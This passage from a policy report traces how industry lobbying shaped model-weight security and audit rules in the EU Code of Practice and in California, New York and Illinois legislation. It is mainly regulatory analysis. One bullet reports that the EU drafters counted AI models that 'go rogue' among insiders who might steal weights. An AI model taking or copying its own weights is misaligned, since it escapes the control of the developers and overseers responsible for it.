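The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. There is little public evidence so far on whether this happens, because the Commission didn't name the companies that received its August request about safety, as Euractiv reports. Signatories also face questions. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the whole Code, for more details after the summer's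 incidents, as Uuk describes.

According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The prospect of extra questions puts pressure on them, but Meta has resisted it for more than a year, and xAI signed only one chapter.

### The Signatory Taskforce

On 2 February 2026, the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help companies apply the Code consistently. Membership is voluntary, and most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. A document called the Vademecum contains the taskforce's rules of procedure and member list.

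The Taskforce could be useful for weight security because the Code leaves many terms undefined. If its members agreed on what counts as direct access to weights, for example, a checker could compare how many people have that access at each company.

This arrangement is risky because the members are the same companies the AI Office supervises, and most would benefit from a lenient reading. As chair, the Office can counter this if it has enough security expertise to recognize a weak proposal. Meta has no seat, but a shared reading of the Code would probably affect it too, because the AI Office would use the Code to judge Meta's gap analysis.

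### How a checker should use a signature

A signature identifies the standard to test a company against, but it isn't evidence that the company meets that standard. A company signs the Code by emailing the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind it, such as a senior executive, and no inspection of its servers is required first.

For OpenAI or xAI, a checker can start from the Code's list of measures and treat any missing measure as a gap the company has to explain. The checker can ask Meta the same questions, but Meta didn't sign up to those measures, so the checker has to decide whether Meta's own approach is adequate under Article 55, which it might be. Neither signing nor refusing to sign proves how strong a company's security is, and a company could decline for reasons unrelated to weights, as xAI did with the copyright chapter.

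A business customer who sees "signatory of the EU Code of Practice" in a sales brochure should ask whether the signature covers the Safety and Security chapter, whether that chapter applies to the model on offer, and which of the security measures are already in place. Only the last answer helps the customer judge how hard the weights would be to steal, and it is the company's own statement until someone checks it.

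## What industry asked for while the EU Code was drafted

Independent experts wrote three drafts of the Code before the final version of July 2025, and companies could comment on each one. The drafters added and then removed a named minimum security level, gave developers more freedom over how to protect weights, and made outside security reviews easier to avoid. Companies had asked for some of these changes, but others match no known request, and the drafters rejected several other company requests.

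### How the text changed

The table compares the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024), the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), and the final text by Samwald and colleagues.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
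| Named minimum security level | None | RAND SL3; SL4 or above encouraged if the developer expects states to attack | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent; SL4 required if the developer foresees attackers of the kind SL4 should stop | None; the developer's Security Goal must cover at least insiders and non-state outsiders |
| Protections for stored weights | Broad categories that the developer's measures "could entail" | Seven specific measures, all required | Almost the same seven, as "illustrative examples" | Six specific measures, which the developer must adopt or replace with equivalents |
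| Outside security reviews | One of the possible measures | "Frequent" reviews by an accredited third party | "Regular" reviews "as necessary", as an example | "Regular" reviews "as appropriate", if internal expertise is inadequate |
| How often the developer must assess its framework | Every year, with a report to the board | At least every six months, with a report to the board | Every 12 months, or sooner after a material change | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework; the most capable models also need a new Model Report every six months, with exceptions |

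The final Code is looser than the December draft but much stricter than the November one. In November, the drafters were still asking readers which cybersecurity standards to apply. Whether lobbying appears to have weakened the Code therefore depends on which draft it is compared with.

The drafters required a RAND security level in two of the three drafts. They explained in the second draft that they had added SL3 because people wanted more concrete security measures, and that they expected comments on their choice of level.

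The March draft changed what meeting SL3 meant. The December draft had required security "in line with the RAND SL3 *benchmark*", while the March draft required developers to meet "the RAND SL3 security *goal*" (emphasis added). In RAND's report, a benchmark is a list of measures, and a goal describes the attackers those measures should stop. Under the December wording, a checker could arguably have gone through RAND's list and asked about every missing item. The March wording let a developer leave out items if it could show that its defenses would still stop a cybercrime syndicate. This gave developers more freedom but made compliance harder to check, because it is easier to see whether a company has a measure than to predict whether a syndicate would get past the company's defenses.

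In December, the drafters only encouraged developers to aim for SL4 if they expected state attackers, but in March they made it an obligation.

### Microsoft's request

The clearest published request about weights came from Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent a two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025. The paper called the expectations for security measures, including those on how developers should protect stored weights, "overly prescriptive". It is published in the German Bundestag's lobby register and doesn't name its author, but the register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), identifies the subsidiary.

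Microsoft made three requests that affected weight security:

- replace the detailed measures with "risk-based and outcome-oriented" ones that reflect how risky each protected asset is;
- leave the details to existing technical standards where feasible;
- drop the six-monthly assessments, and have developers report updates when a model's risks change in a major way.

An outcome-oriented rule might require that a thief who steals a disk can't read the weights on it, whereas the December draft prescribed the strength of the encryption and the type of chip that holds the key. Microsoft's point about assets is also reasonable, because the draft applied the same measures to every version and copy of the unreleased weights, and to related assets such as unpublished algorithms. A barely trained model would have needed as much protection as a finished one.

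Microsoft argued that assessing frameworks on a fixed six-month schedule would divert safety engineers and researchers to "redundant documentation". That is a fair concern if little has changed since the last assessment. But the drafters noted in the third draft that some security measures can take up to a year to put in place. With yearly assessments, a gap that opens just after one assessment could last 24 months, because it could go unnoticed for 12 and take another 12 to close. With assessments every six months, it would last about 18 months at most.

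The German ministry wasn't writing the Code, and the deadline for written comments on the second draft had passed on 15 January. But the drafters met representatives of EU member states, so a government that agreed with Microsoft could have passed on the company's arguments. Microsoft may also have made the same points to the drafters directly.

In a later paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft welcomed several improvements but still found some provisions "overly complex, inflexible" or beyond what the AI Act requires. Microsoft sent the paper to the same ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the Lobbyregister entry.

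### What other companies complained about

Most of the other published complaints were about copyright, disclosure and outside testing of models. In March 2025, CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, objected to the third draft's copyright and transparency rules and to its outside risk assessments. Those assessments were mainly tests of what models can do, so CCIA was not objecting to outside checks on how companies guard their weights. In July, it complained that the final Code still placed a disproportionate burden on AI providers.

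An unsigned German paper from March 2025, *AI Act Code of Practice*, has similar priorities. It opposes the copyright rules, compulsory outside risk assessments and the long list of required disclosures, but it doesn't object to protecting weights. It also warns that disclosing too much about a model's parameters and training infrastructure could create cybersecurity risks. Microsoft made a related argument in its February paper, which opposed giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models and noted that companies currently give access only to selected assessors, under security and confidentiality restrictions.

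Secrecy also protects trade secrets and saves companies work, so a checker should ask which details would help a thief. A thief could use a model's parameter count, for instance, to estimate how large a file to look for, but not to get into the server that holds it.

Companies responded more favorably to the final text. Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, praised the text's "additional flexibility" and seemed particularly pleased with how it protects trade secrets. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* quoted Google as saying that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals". Google still had objections and Meta refused to sign, but neither company singled out the protection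 of weights among its reasons.

Politicians who criticized the Code weren't focused on weights either. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary" in the third draft. Because companies and politicians were both focused on other issues, the drafters may have faced less outside pressure when rewriting the security section than the rest of the Code.

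### What companies asked for and got

The switch to flexible security measures is the change that most closely matches an industry request. A month after Microsoft's paper reached the ministry, the drafters turned the seven compulsory protections for stored weights into examples. In the third draft, they said they were responding to "feedback about the prescriptiveness of security measures" and had adopted an "outcome-based approach", a phrase close to Microsoft's wording. They didn't say who had given the feedback.

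The drafters wrote that "many stakeholders, in particular providers" feared the framework assessments would create too much paperwork for too little benefit, and strongly preferred assessments after material changes to assessments at fixed intervals. The drafters then doubled the interval from six months to 12 and dropped a separate assessment of whether the developer had followed its framework. This is the strongest evidence of industry influence on the security rules, because the drafters named providers as a main source of the request. The change restored the interval from November 2024, so providers reversed an increase in how often assessments were required rather than weakening the original proposal.

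Companies also got some relief for less risky models. In March, after feedback about proportionality, the drafters let developers prioritize the models that pose the greatest risks, such as later versions of a model over earlier ones. In the final Code, Samwald and colleagues let developers phase in security measures as a model becomes more capable. This gives Microsoft much of what it had asked for, which was protection that varied with the risk of each asset.

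The drafters also made the Code harder to check by removing all of its performance indicators in March. The December draft had included possible indicators with numerical targets, such as having all the required protections on 100% of the copies and versions of unreleased weights. Another possible indicator was a positive assessment from an external auditor, either of the framework's adequacy or of the developer's adherence to it. This was as close as the Code came to the audit that Illinois later required. Microsoft had asked the drafters to make the indicators as streamlined and outcome-oriented as possible. The drafters wrote that some people had misread the indicators as compulsory. Even with an optional indicator, developers that hired an auditor could have used the result to set themselves apart from those that didn't.

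The public will also learn less about security measures under the final Code. In March, the drafters wanted the public versions of frameworks and Model Reports to describe these measures in "the greatest level of detail possible", without weakening security or revealing too much sensitive commercial information. Now the published summary of a Model Report needs only high-level descriptions. This change fits the complaints about disclosure, but a security engineer might have asked for it too. The AI Office still receives the full Model Report.

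### What the drafters refused

Companies lost part of the flexibility they had won in March. The final Code again makes the listed protections for stored weights the default, and a developer has to justify any substitute. This compromise is better for anyone checking compliance than the March version, which listed the protections only as examples that a developer could ignore without explaining why.

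Microsoft's request to rely on technical standards also mostly failed. Microsoft suggested eight standards or groups of standards. The second draft already cited four of them, including ISO 27001 and a widely used catalog of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. In March, the drafters kept those four and added none of the others. In the final Code, they removed those four from the list of security measures. A developer may still be able to rely on international standards where they cover the same measures, but it can't skip the list just because it has an ISO certificate.

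The drafters also restored two paperwork requirements that providers had disliked. The yearly assessment of the framework must again cover whether the developer has followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. They also reinstated a six-month deadline, this time for the Model Report.

The new deadline applies to a developer's most capable models on the market, and the updated report must include the current Security Goal and security measures. The AI Office could therefore receive an updated description of a company's weight security twice a year. In the March draft, the drafters said that Model Reports needed updating only after a material change, so the final Code is stricter than the version companies had last commented on.

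The exceptions make the six-monthly update less useful for weight security, though. A developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, even if its security has. For example, a company that moved an unchanged model to a new data center with weaker locks wouldn't need a new report under the six-month rule. A separate rule would require one, but only if the company had reason to believe that the move had materially undermined its case that the model's risks were acceptable.

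### Changes with no known request

The most visible of the final changes was the removal of RAND SL3, which Microsoft didn't ask for in its February paper. Microsoft's April complaint about inflexible provisions could have included SL3, but so could a complaint from anyone else who found the third draft too rigid.

Removing the name SL3 probably changed less than it seems to, because the outside attackers that every Security Goal must cover still resemble those that SL3 is meant to stop. But developers no longer have a public benchmark that comes with its own list of measures. A checker could have compared a company's defenses with RAND's published list for SL3, and now must instead use the company's own Goal, the glossary and the Code's list.

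The change to outside security reviews matters more. The December draft would have required every signatory to have frequent reviews by an accredited third party, but the July text let a signatory avoid them if it considered its own expertise adequate. The drafters had made general concessions about prescriptive measures, but Microsoft's February paper didn't mention outside security reviews, and CCIA's objections concerned the assessment of risks from models.

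The new condition resembles one in another part of the second draft. That part required a developer to have outsiders assess a model if it lacked the expertise to do so itself, or if it couldn't show that the model posed no more risk than those already on the market. Providers had complained that compulsory outside assessments could become a form of pre-approval. In the final Code, a developer can no longer avoid outside model evaluations by citing its own expertise, but it can avoid outside security reviews that way. The requirement for outside model evaluations, which companies publicly opposed, therefore survived better than the one for outside security reviews, which they seem to have said little about.

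The final Code also protects less than the drafts did. Its specific protections are only for weights, while all three drafts also covered the information needed to train a model. In March, the drafters listed "algorithmic insights, training data, or training code" as examples. A thief with the training code and data would still need a great deal of computing power to reproduce the model, so the weights are more urgent to protect. But a well-funded rival or a government might have that computing power, and could also use the stolen methods to build its next model. Microsoft had asked the drafters to distinguish between assets by risk, but had not asked them to drop any.

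The two earlier lists had called for developers to store weights on dedicated devices that held only equally sensitive material, but this measure was also dropped between March and July. It could have been awkward for a company that uses shared cloud storage. Microsoft had objected to the whole list without singling out this measure.

Several changes without a known request made the rules tougher:

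- In March, the drafters counted AI models among the insiders who might steal weights, to account for models that go rogue while a company is using them internally.
- Also in March, they specified that checks on who can access the weights should happen at least every six months. The December draft had required them only "on a regular basis".
- In July, they restored a limit on the number of people with direct access, which had been in the December draft but not among the March examples.
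- They also added periodic tests of employees' integrity.

Companies had no obvious reason to lobby for any of these, which suggests that the drafters were making their own judgments about security throughout, as well as responding to complaints about the burden.

### Did model providers have privileged access?

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, published a study of how the Code was being written. After interviewing insiders and analyzing lobbying papers, they concluded that large technology companies had privileged access and used it to weaken the rules. The Commission denied that companies had privileged access.

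The official record supports part of each account. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described a process with around 1,000 stakeholders, all of whom could join the relevant working groups. The process also included dedicated workshops for model providers and member state representatives. In March 2025, the drafters were still planning to invite civil society groups and downstream businesses to extra workshops. Providers had already had theirs, which the drafters mentioned in the second draft three months earlier.

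Model providers therefore had an additional channel, and they had it sooner. This had a practical reason, since a provider's engineers know whether a measure would work on a cluster of thousands of chips, and the drafters could learn more from an hour with them than from a short survey answer. The AI Act also gives providers a special role, since the AI Office may invite them to help draw up codes, while civil society and academics may support the process. But providers have the most to gain from weak rules, and other participants can't challenge a claim that a measure is impractical if they aren't present to hear it.

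The study's method is better suited to showing who had access than who caused a particular change. An insider can describe which meetings took place and who attended, but may not know why the drafters changed a sentence weeks later. People who felt excluded may also have been more willing to be interviewed. For weight security, the study's conclusion about access is therefore more convincing than the broader claim that this access weakened the rules, especially since several security rules became stricter.

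### Why a match doesn't prove influence

Microsoft asked for outcome-oriented security measures in February, and the drafters adopted them in March. But the drafters had already favored this approach for safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. In the December draft, they wrote that an "outcome-based approach is likely most effective" for such measures, and worried that a fixed list could become outdated or even "actively counterproductive". They could have applied the same reasoning to security without being lobbied.

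Companies could also have influenced the second draft. According to the Lobbyregister entry, Microsoft sent the German ministry another paper on 13 December 2024, six days before that draft came out. But the drafters were already trying to balance concrete requirements with flexibility in the first draft, which they wrote before anyone could comment on their text.

Security experts had their own reasons to want flexible rules. RAND's own experts had disagreed about the measures for SL3 and above, so an expert with no ties to industry could easily have objected to making such a list compulsory. The drafters received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 to one on the second, so Microsoft's response would have been one of hundreds.

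A match between what companies requested and what the Code says is weak evidence of their influence if the change was likely anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that companies had real influence over the security section. Suppose also that the drafters were 90% likely to make the measures more flexible with that influence and 60% likely without it. Learning that the drafters made the measures more flexible should then raise the estimate of influence only from 50% to 60% (0.45/0.75). The match would be much stronger evidence if hardly anyone except the companies had wanted the change.

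Industry very likely influenced the move to less frequent assessments, because the drafters said the concerns came mainly from providers, and security experts have less reason than providers to care about paperwork. It is plausible that industry also influenced the flexible measures, though experts wanted similar things. There is too little public evidence to tell whether it influenced the removal of SL3 or the new condition on outside reviews. The survey responses to the third draft and notes from the provider workshops could show whether a company proposed either change before the drafters made it.

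## What industry asked for in California, New York and Illinois

Industry's influence on weight security rules is easier to trace in California than in the EU, because California lawmakers published letters from companies and trade groups and explained their reasons for weakening a bill. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to protect their models and pay for yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it. The law California enacted a year later requires developers only to describe their security practices and do what they described. New York also dropped an audit requirement. Illinois kept one in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and the main technology trade groups opposed it.

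### SB 1047 and the duty to secure the model

State senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who can combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception. That describes a capable intelligence agency, so SB 1047 was more explicit about such attackers than the EU Code, which doesn't name states.

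People can disagree about what is "reasonable," but the bill also made compliance easier to check. It required the developer to write a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of today's frameworks, in enough detail that an outsider could readily tell whether the company had followed it. A promise to "use industry-standard controls" would probably have been too vague to meet that requirement.

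From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the section containing the cybersecurity duty. The auditor would therefore have had to judge whether the protections were reasonable and whether the developer had kept its own promises. A state agency would have issued binding rules for the audits, and the Attorney General could have read the full report. The state could have fined auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly.

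Illinois later adopted much of this audit clause, including the assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature, but without a minimum security standard for the auditor to apply.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any theft or escape of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, even if no one had yet been hurt.

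### What companies said about the security and audit provisions

Much of the opposition concerned parts of the bill other than weight security. CCIA (2024) asked the governor for a veto, arguing first that the bill would make developers liable for harm from models that other people built on theirs, which would deter them from releasing large models openly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the United States' lead in AI.

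OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted federal policies instead of "a patchwork of state laws", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* reports that the company thought national security risks, such as biological weapons, were "best managed by the federal government and agencies".

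Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). If he was right, OpenAI's only stated objection was to a state imposing the cybersecurity duty and the audit, not to the requirements themselves.

Anthropic (2024) gave a much more detailed response in a letter on 23 July, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to require safety protocols but "not prescribe or enforce what is in" them. Under its proposal, the state could have acted before any harm occurred only if a developer had no protocol, didn't implement it or made false statements about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would have helped determine whether the developer was liable.

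Anthropic's plan would have weakened the cybersecurity duty considerably, though it didn't single that duty out. If a developer's protocol promised little security, the state would usually have had to wait for a disaster before it could object, and the disaster might come years after a thief copied the weights.

Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for fixed rules. When it first applied its own safety policy to a product launch, it found many ambiguities, even though its leaders had spent months refining the text. This is a good argument for flexibility in how companies test models for dangerous abilities, but a weaker one for flexibility in encryption and access controls, which other industries had used for decades.

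Two of Anthropic's smaller requests affected weights more directly. At the time, SB 1047 included deleting a model's weights as a possible remedy. Anthropic proposed "full securing" instead, meaning the developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies and store those to a high security standard. Neither remedy appears in the final bill's enforcement section. Anthropic also asked for 15 days to report incidents, because a 72-hour deadline could distract the people responding to them. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline in SB 1047 but chose 15 days for SB 53 a year later.

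### The amendments and the veto

In August 2024, legislators amended the bill to remove a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrow the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain. CCIA thought the amendments had made only minor changes to the bill.

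The audit still worried Anthropic. Auditors would have had to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" under rules the state hadn't yet written. Anthropic thought this could lead to clear standards and a healthy audit market if the state handled it well, but otherwise to audits that neglected the main safety issues. It didn't ask Newsom to reject the audit, though, and it listed outside auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable. It also suggested that prescriptive rules might make more sense in "as little as 2-3 years", which meant August 2026 at the earliest.

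Legislators made the audit requirement stricter in one respect. In its June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed starting the audits in 2028, but the final bill moved the start up to 2026.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether anyone would use a model in a high-risk setting and wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, and said California had a role in regulating national security risks.

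None of these reasons was specific to cybersecurity or audits. The objection about size is weaker for weight security than for other risks, because a thief saves the most money by stealing an expensive model. But a small model that was unusually good at designing pathogens might also be worth stealing, and SB 1047 wouldn't have required anyone to protect it.

### How SB 53 turned protection into description

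After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts whose report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener based SB 53 on it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, shows that the bill then required developers to describe "in specific detail" how they secured unreleased weights. The bill no longer required them to have reasonable security.

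The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups objected even to requiring developers to describe their security "in specific detail". They compared it to a bank publishing the location of its security cameras, its guards' protocols and how often it empties the vault. They wanted developers to be able to describe their security more generally. The enacted law dropped the phrase and requires only a description of how a developer "approaches" security.

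In September, the Chamber, CCIA and TechNet (a network of technology executives) thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill in several ways "to address opposition concerns". These statements are much stronger evidence of influence than a later draft that resembles a company's request, because both sides acknowledged the connection.

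The table compares SB 1047 with two versions of SB 53. The July version includes the amendments that the committee proposed at the hearing.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Implement reasonable protections, including against advanced persistent threats | Describe "in specific detail" how the developer secures unreleased weights | Describe how the developer "approaches" securing unreleased weights |
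| Theft of weights | Report within 72 hours if it demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm | Report within 15 days, whatever the consequences | Report within 15 days, but only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026, including the cybersecurity duty | Every year from 2030, against the developer's own protocol | None |
| Revenue threshold | None, but training had to cost over $100 million | $100 million | $500 million |

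The July version would have required a developer with $300 million in revenue to publish its security practices, but the enacted law does not.

The change to theft reporting is a serious loss for weight security. The July version may have been too broad, since an engineer who opened a file without permission could have triggered a report. SB 1047's test would have excluded such trivial cases and still covered a major theft. The enacted test excludes almost every theft, because stolen weights rarely injure anyone within days. The trade groups had complained in July about vague triggers and about incidents involving models that other companies had modified, but they hadn't specifically asked lawmakers to exempt thefts that caused no injury.

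Some of the changes made SB 53 stricter. The July version required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols, and the final text added "comply with". The July version also capped the penalty for an unknowing violation at $10,000 if it created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and gave the developer 30 days to fix a first violation of this kind. The enacted law has no grace period, although the trade groups asked in September for at least 60 days to fix violations. Its $1 million maximum applies to every kind of violation, so a developer that unknowingly left a copy of its weights unencrypted, despite promising to encrypt them, could face a larger penalty than under the July version.

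### The audit that California dropped

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit that was weaker than SB 1047's, because it would have tested developers only against their own protocols, with which they had to comply substantially. The auditor would also have had to report any part of a protocol that was too unclear to check. That would have identified vague promises such as "appropriate security measures", even if the developer had technically broken none of them. Illinois's law has no equivalent requirement.

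The committee compared developers without outside oversight to students who grade their own exams. It acknowledged that there were few qualified auditors, so it delayed the requirement until 2030 to give them four years to prepare. It argued that government should help create markets that serve the public when economic forces don't.

The clause required the auditor to have staff or contractors with expertise in corporate compliance and in the safety of AI models. It did not require expertise in cybersecurity, which left a gap for weight security.

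Legislators had removed the audit by 5 September. The committee listed the removal among the changes that addressed opposition concerns, but didn't identify who had asked for it. The published letters don't show this either, because the trade groups' July letter addressed a version of the bill from before the committee added the audit, and they wrote their September letter after legislators removed it.

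### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic was the only large AI developer on the September list of supporters. In its endorsement, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", but it didn't specify whether those included SB 1047's cybersecurity duty.

In an August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic had itself warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It also recommended stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes or regulation through insurance.

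OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed as supporters or opponents. They may still have taken a side, because a company can leave lobbying to a trade group. CCIA, whose European arm includes Google and Meta, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as writing into law voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. That may have made it harder for those companies to oppose the bill publicly.

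### New York's missing audit

The RAISE Act also lost an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York initially passed the requirement, but that it was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The paper doesn't identify the companies involved or what they said about weight security.

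Lawmakers may have removed the audit earlier than this account suggests. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between the RAISE Act and SB 53, but it cited an earlier print of the New York bill. In September, the committee compared the two bills again and left audits out of the comparison, although SB 53 no longer required any. The committee had probably noticed its mistake, and New York's lawmakers had probably removed the audit before they passed the bill. If so, any industry pressure to remove it came before the negotiations over the final text.

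New York did keep its requirement to describe security "in detail", similar to the one that trade groups had persuaded California to drop.

### Why the audit survived in Illinois

Illinois's House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to the law firm Akerman.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, said the law would help "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". CCIA, TechNet, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill or its audit requirement. The Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, sent lawmakers a letter on the morning of the House vote.

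Illinois's audit requirement probably survived more because two leading developers supported it than because it was modest in scope and didn't start until 2028. California's legislators dropped an equally modest audit that would have started even later, in 2030. The developers' support undermined the argument that frontier companies couldn't accept an audit. Akerman also describes Governor JB Pritzker as enthusiastic about the bill, whereas California's legislators were writing for a governor who had vetoed their last attempt.

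Supporting the audit may also have committed OpenAI and Anthropic to little extra work. An auditor checks a company against its own framework, and companies that already pay for outside security reviews have less new work to do than rivals that don't. Their support, even if sincere, is therefore weaker evidence that they would accept an audit against a demanding public standard.

### Matching state laws as a national standard

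OpenAI's support reflected a change of strategy. Its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told *WIRED* that the company now wanted states to pass a series of similar laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". If several large states adopt nearly identical rules, developers will probably follow them everywhere, which would create a national standard in practice without an act of Congress.

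In 2024, OpenAI argued that state laws would create a patchwork. It later became willing to let states write the rules, but it still favored one set for the whole country.

The patchwork argument is fairly weak for the current duties to protect weights. A developer usually protects the same copies of a model whichever state its users live in, and the three laws describe the duty in nearly the same words, so one detailed framework could satisfy all of them. Even if one state required encryption and another required two-person approval, a developer could do both. The laws would conflict only if obeying one meant breaking another, for example if one state made developers publish something that another ordered them to keep secret.

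OpenAI's point about national security is stronger. A state agency is unlikely to know which software flaws a foreign intelligence service is exploiting, or to have classified warnings it can share with a developer. But a state doesn't need classified information to check whether former employees can still access the weights. Anthropic also pointed out in 2024 that California could use federal guidance, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

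Illinois lawmakers accepted part of the argument for federal rules. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said, "The states shouldn't be doing this", but argued that Congress had left them no choice. The law's option to follow an equivalent federal standard reflects the same view.

The federal government has been less accommodating of state AI laws. Akerman describes a December 2025 executive order that directed federal agencies to work toward overriding state laws with federal ones (preemption). The Justice Department set up a task force to find state AI laws to challenge, and Commerce Department officials suggested withholding broadband funding from states that regulate AI.

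Akerman expects the Illinois law to be hard to defeat in court. A challenger could argue that it burdens interstate commerce, because a developer can't have separate safety practices for Illinois. But the Supreme Court has urged "extreme caution" before striking down state laws that don't discriminate against other states. A developer could also claim that the law compels speech. Courts are more lenient when a law requires companies to disclose facts than when it requires them to take a position on a political controversy, and describing how a company protects its weights is closer to disclosing facts.

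A disadvantage of a single standard is that a state wanting stronger protection for weights would have to depart from it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants states to do that by setting substantive standards for frameworks. It thinks the resulting patchwork of state laws could eventually push Congress to pass a strong national law.

### Who should see the details?

The trade groups' comparison with a bank's blueprint is reasonable for some details, such as alarm thresholds. But the July 2025 version of SB 53 already let developers redact whatever was necessary for cybersecurity. The Chamber of Progress replied that even explaining a redaction could reveal vulnerabilities. That seems unlikely if the explanation is only "we removed the alarm threshold". The bill also let developers leave out explanations that would themselves cause harm.

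Another option is to show the details only to officials or auditors, but trade groups have raised security objections to this too. In September 2025, the Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet worried that criminals or foreign adversaries could steal the confidential risk summaries that developers send to California. In 2026, the Chamber of Progress complained that Illinois would make companies "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors". Each concern is legitimate, but if lawmakers accepted all of them, nobody outside a company could check its security.

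### Is it too early for audits?

In Illinois, the trade groups mainly objected that there was no agreed way to do the audits. CCIA argued that the state lacked the infrastructure, standards and qualified evaluators for them, and that they could become "process for process's sake". It wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut were doing. TechNet objected that, without national standards, private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

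Didech replied that an auditing industry was already developing and included large international accounting firms. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights adds that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the law will create demand for expertise. It also argues that checking a company against its own framework doesn't require agreement on what makes a model safe. It suggests that the Illinois agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

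The lack of standards, like the shortage of auditors, is less of a problem for weight security, since an auditor can use existing methods to check whether a company reviews access as often as it promised. But TechNet is right that some judgments would be subjective, such as whether "appropriate" controls are in place.

SB 1047 would have addressed the lack of standards by having a state agency write rules for auditors. In 2024, Anthropic worried that those rules might be too rigid or badly designed. Illinois avoided that risk by leaving the standards to the auditing profession, but trade groups then complained that no standards existed. The kind of study CCIA wanted could help, but it would be more useful if done alongside a few trial audits than if used as a reason to delay them.

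### How developers' positions changed

OpenAI's position changed the most. It opposed SB 1047, which would have required cybersecurity protections before training began. By August 2026, according to *Fortune*, OpenAI wanted California to mandate stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The table leaves out the RAISE Act because accounts of how it lost its audit requirement don't name any developers.

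| Developer | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | SB 315, 2026 | Position on weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
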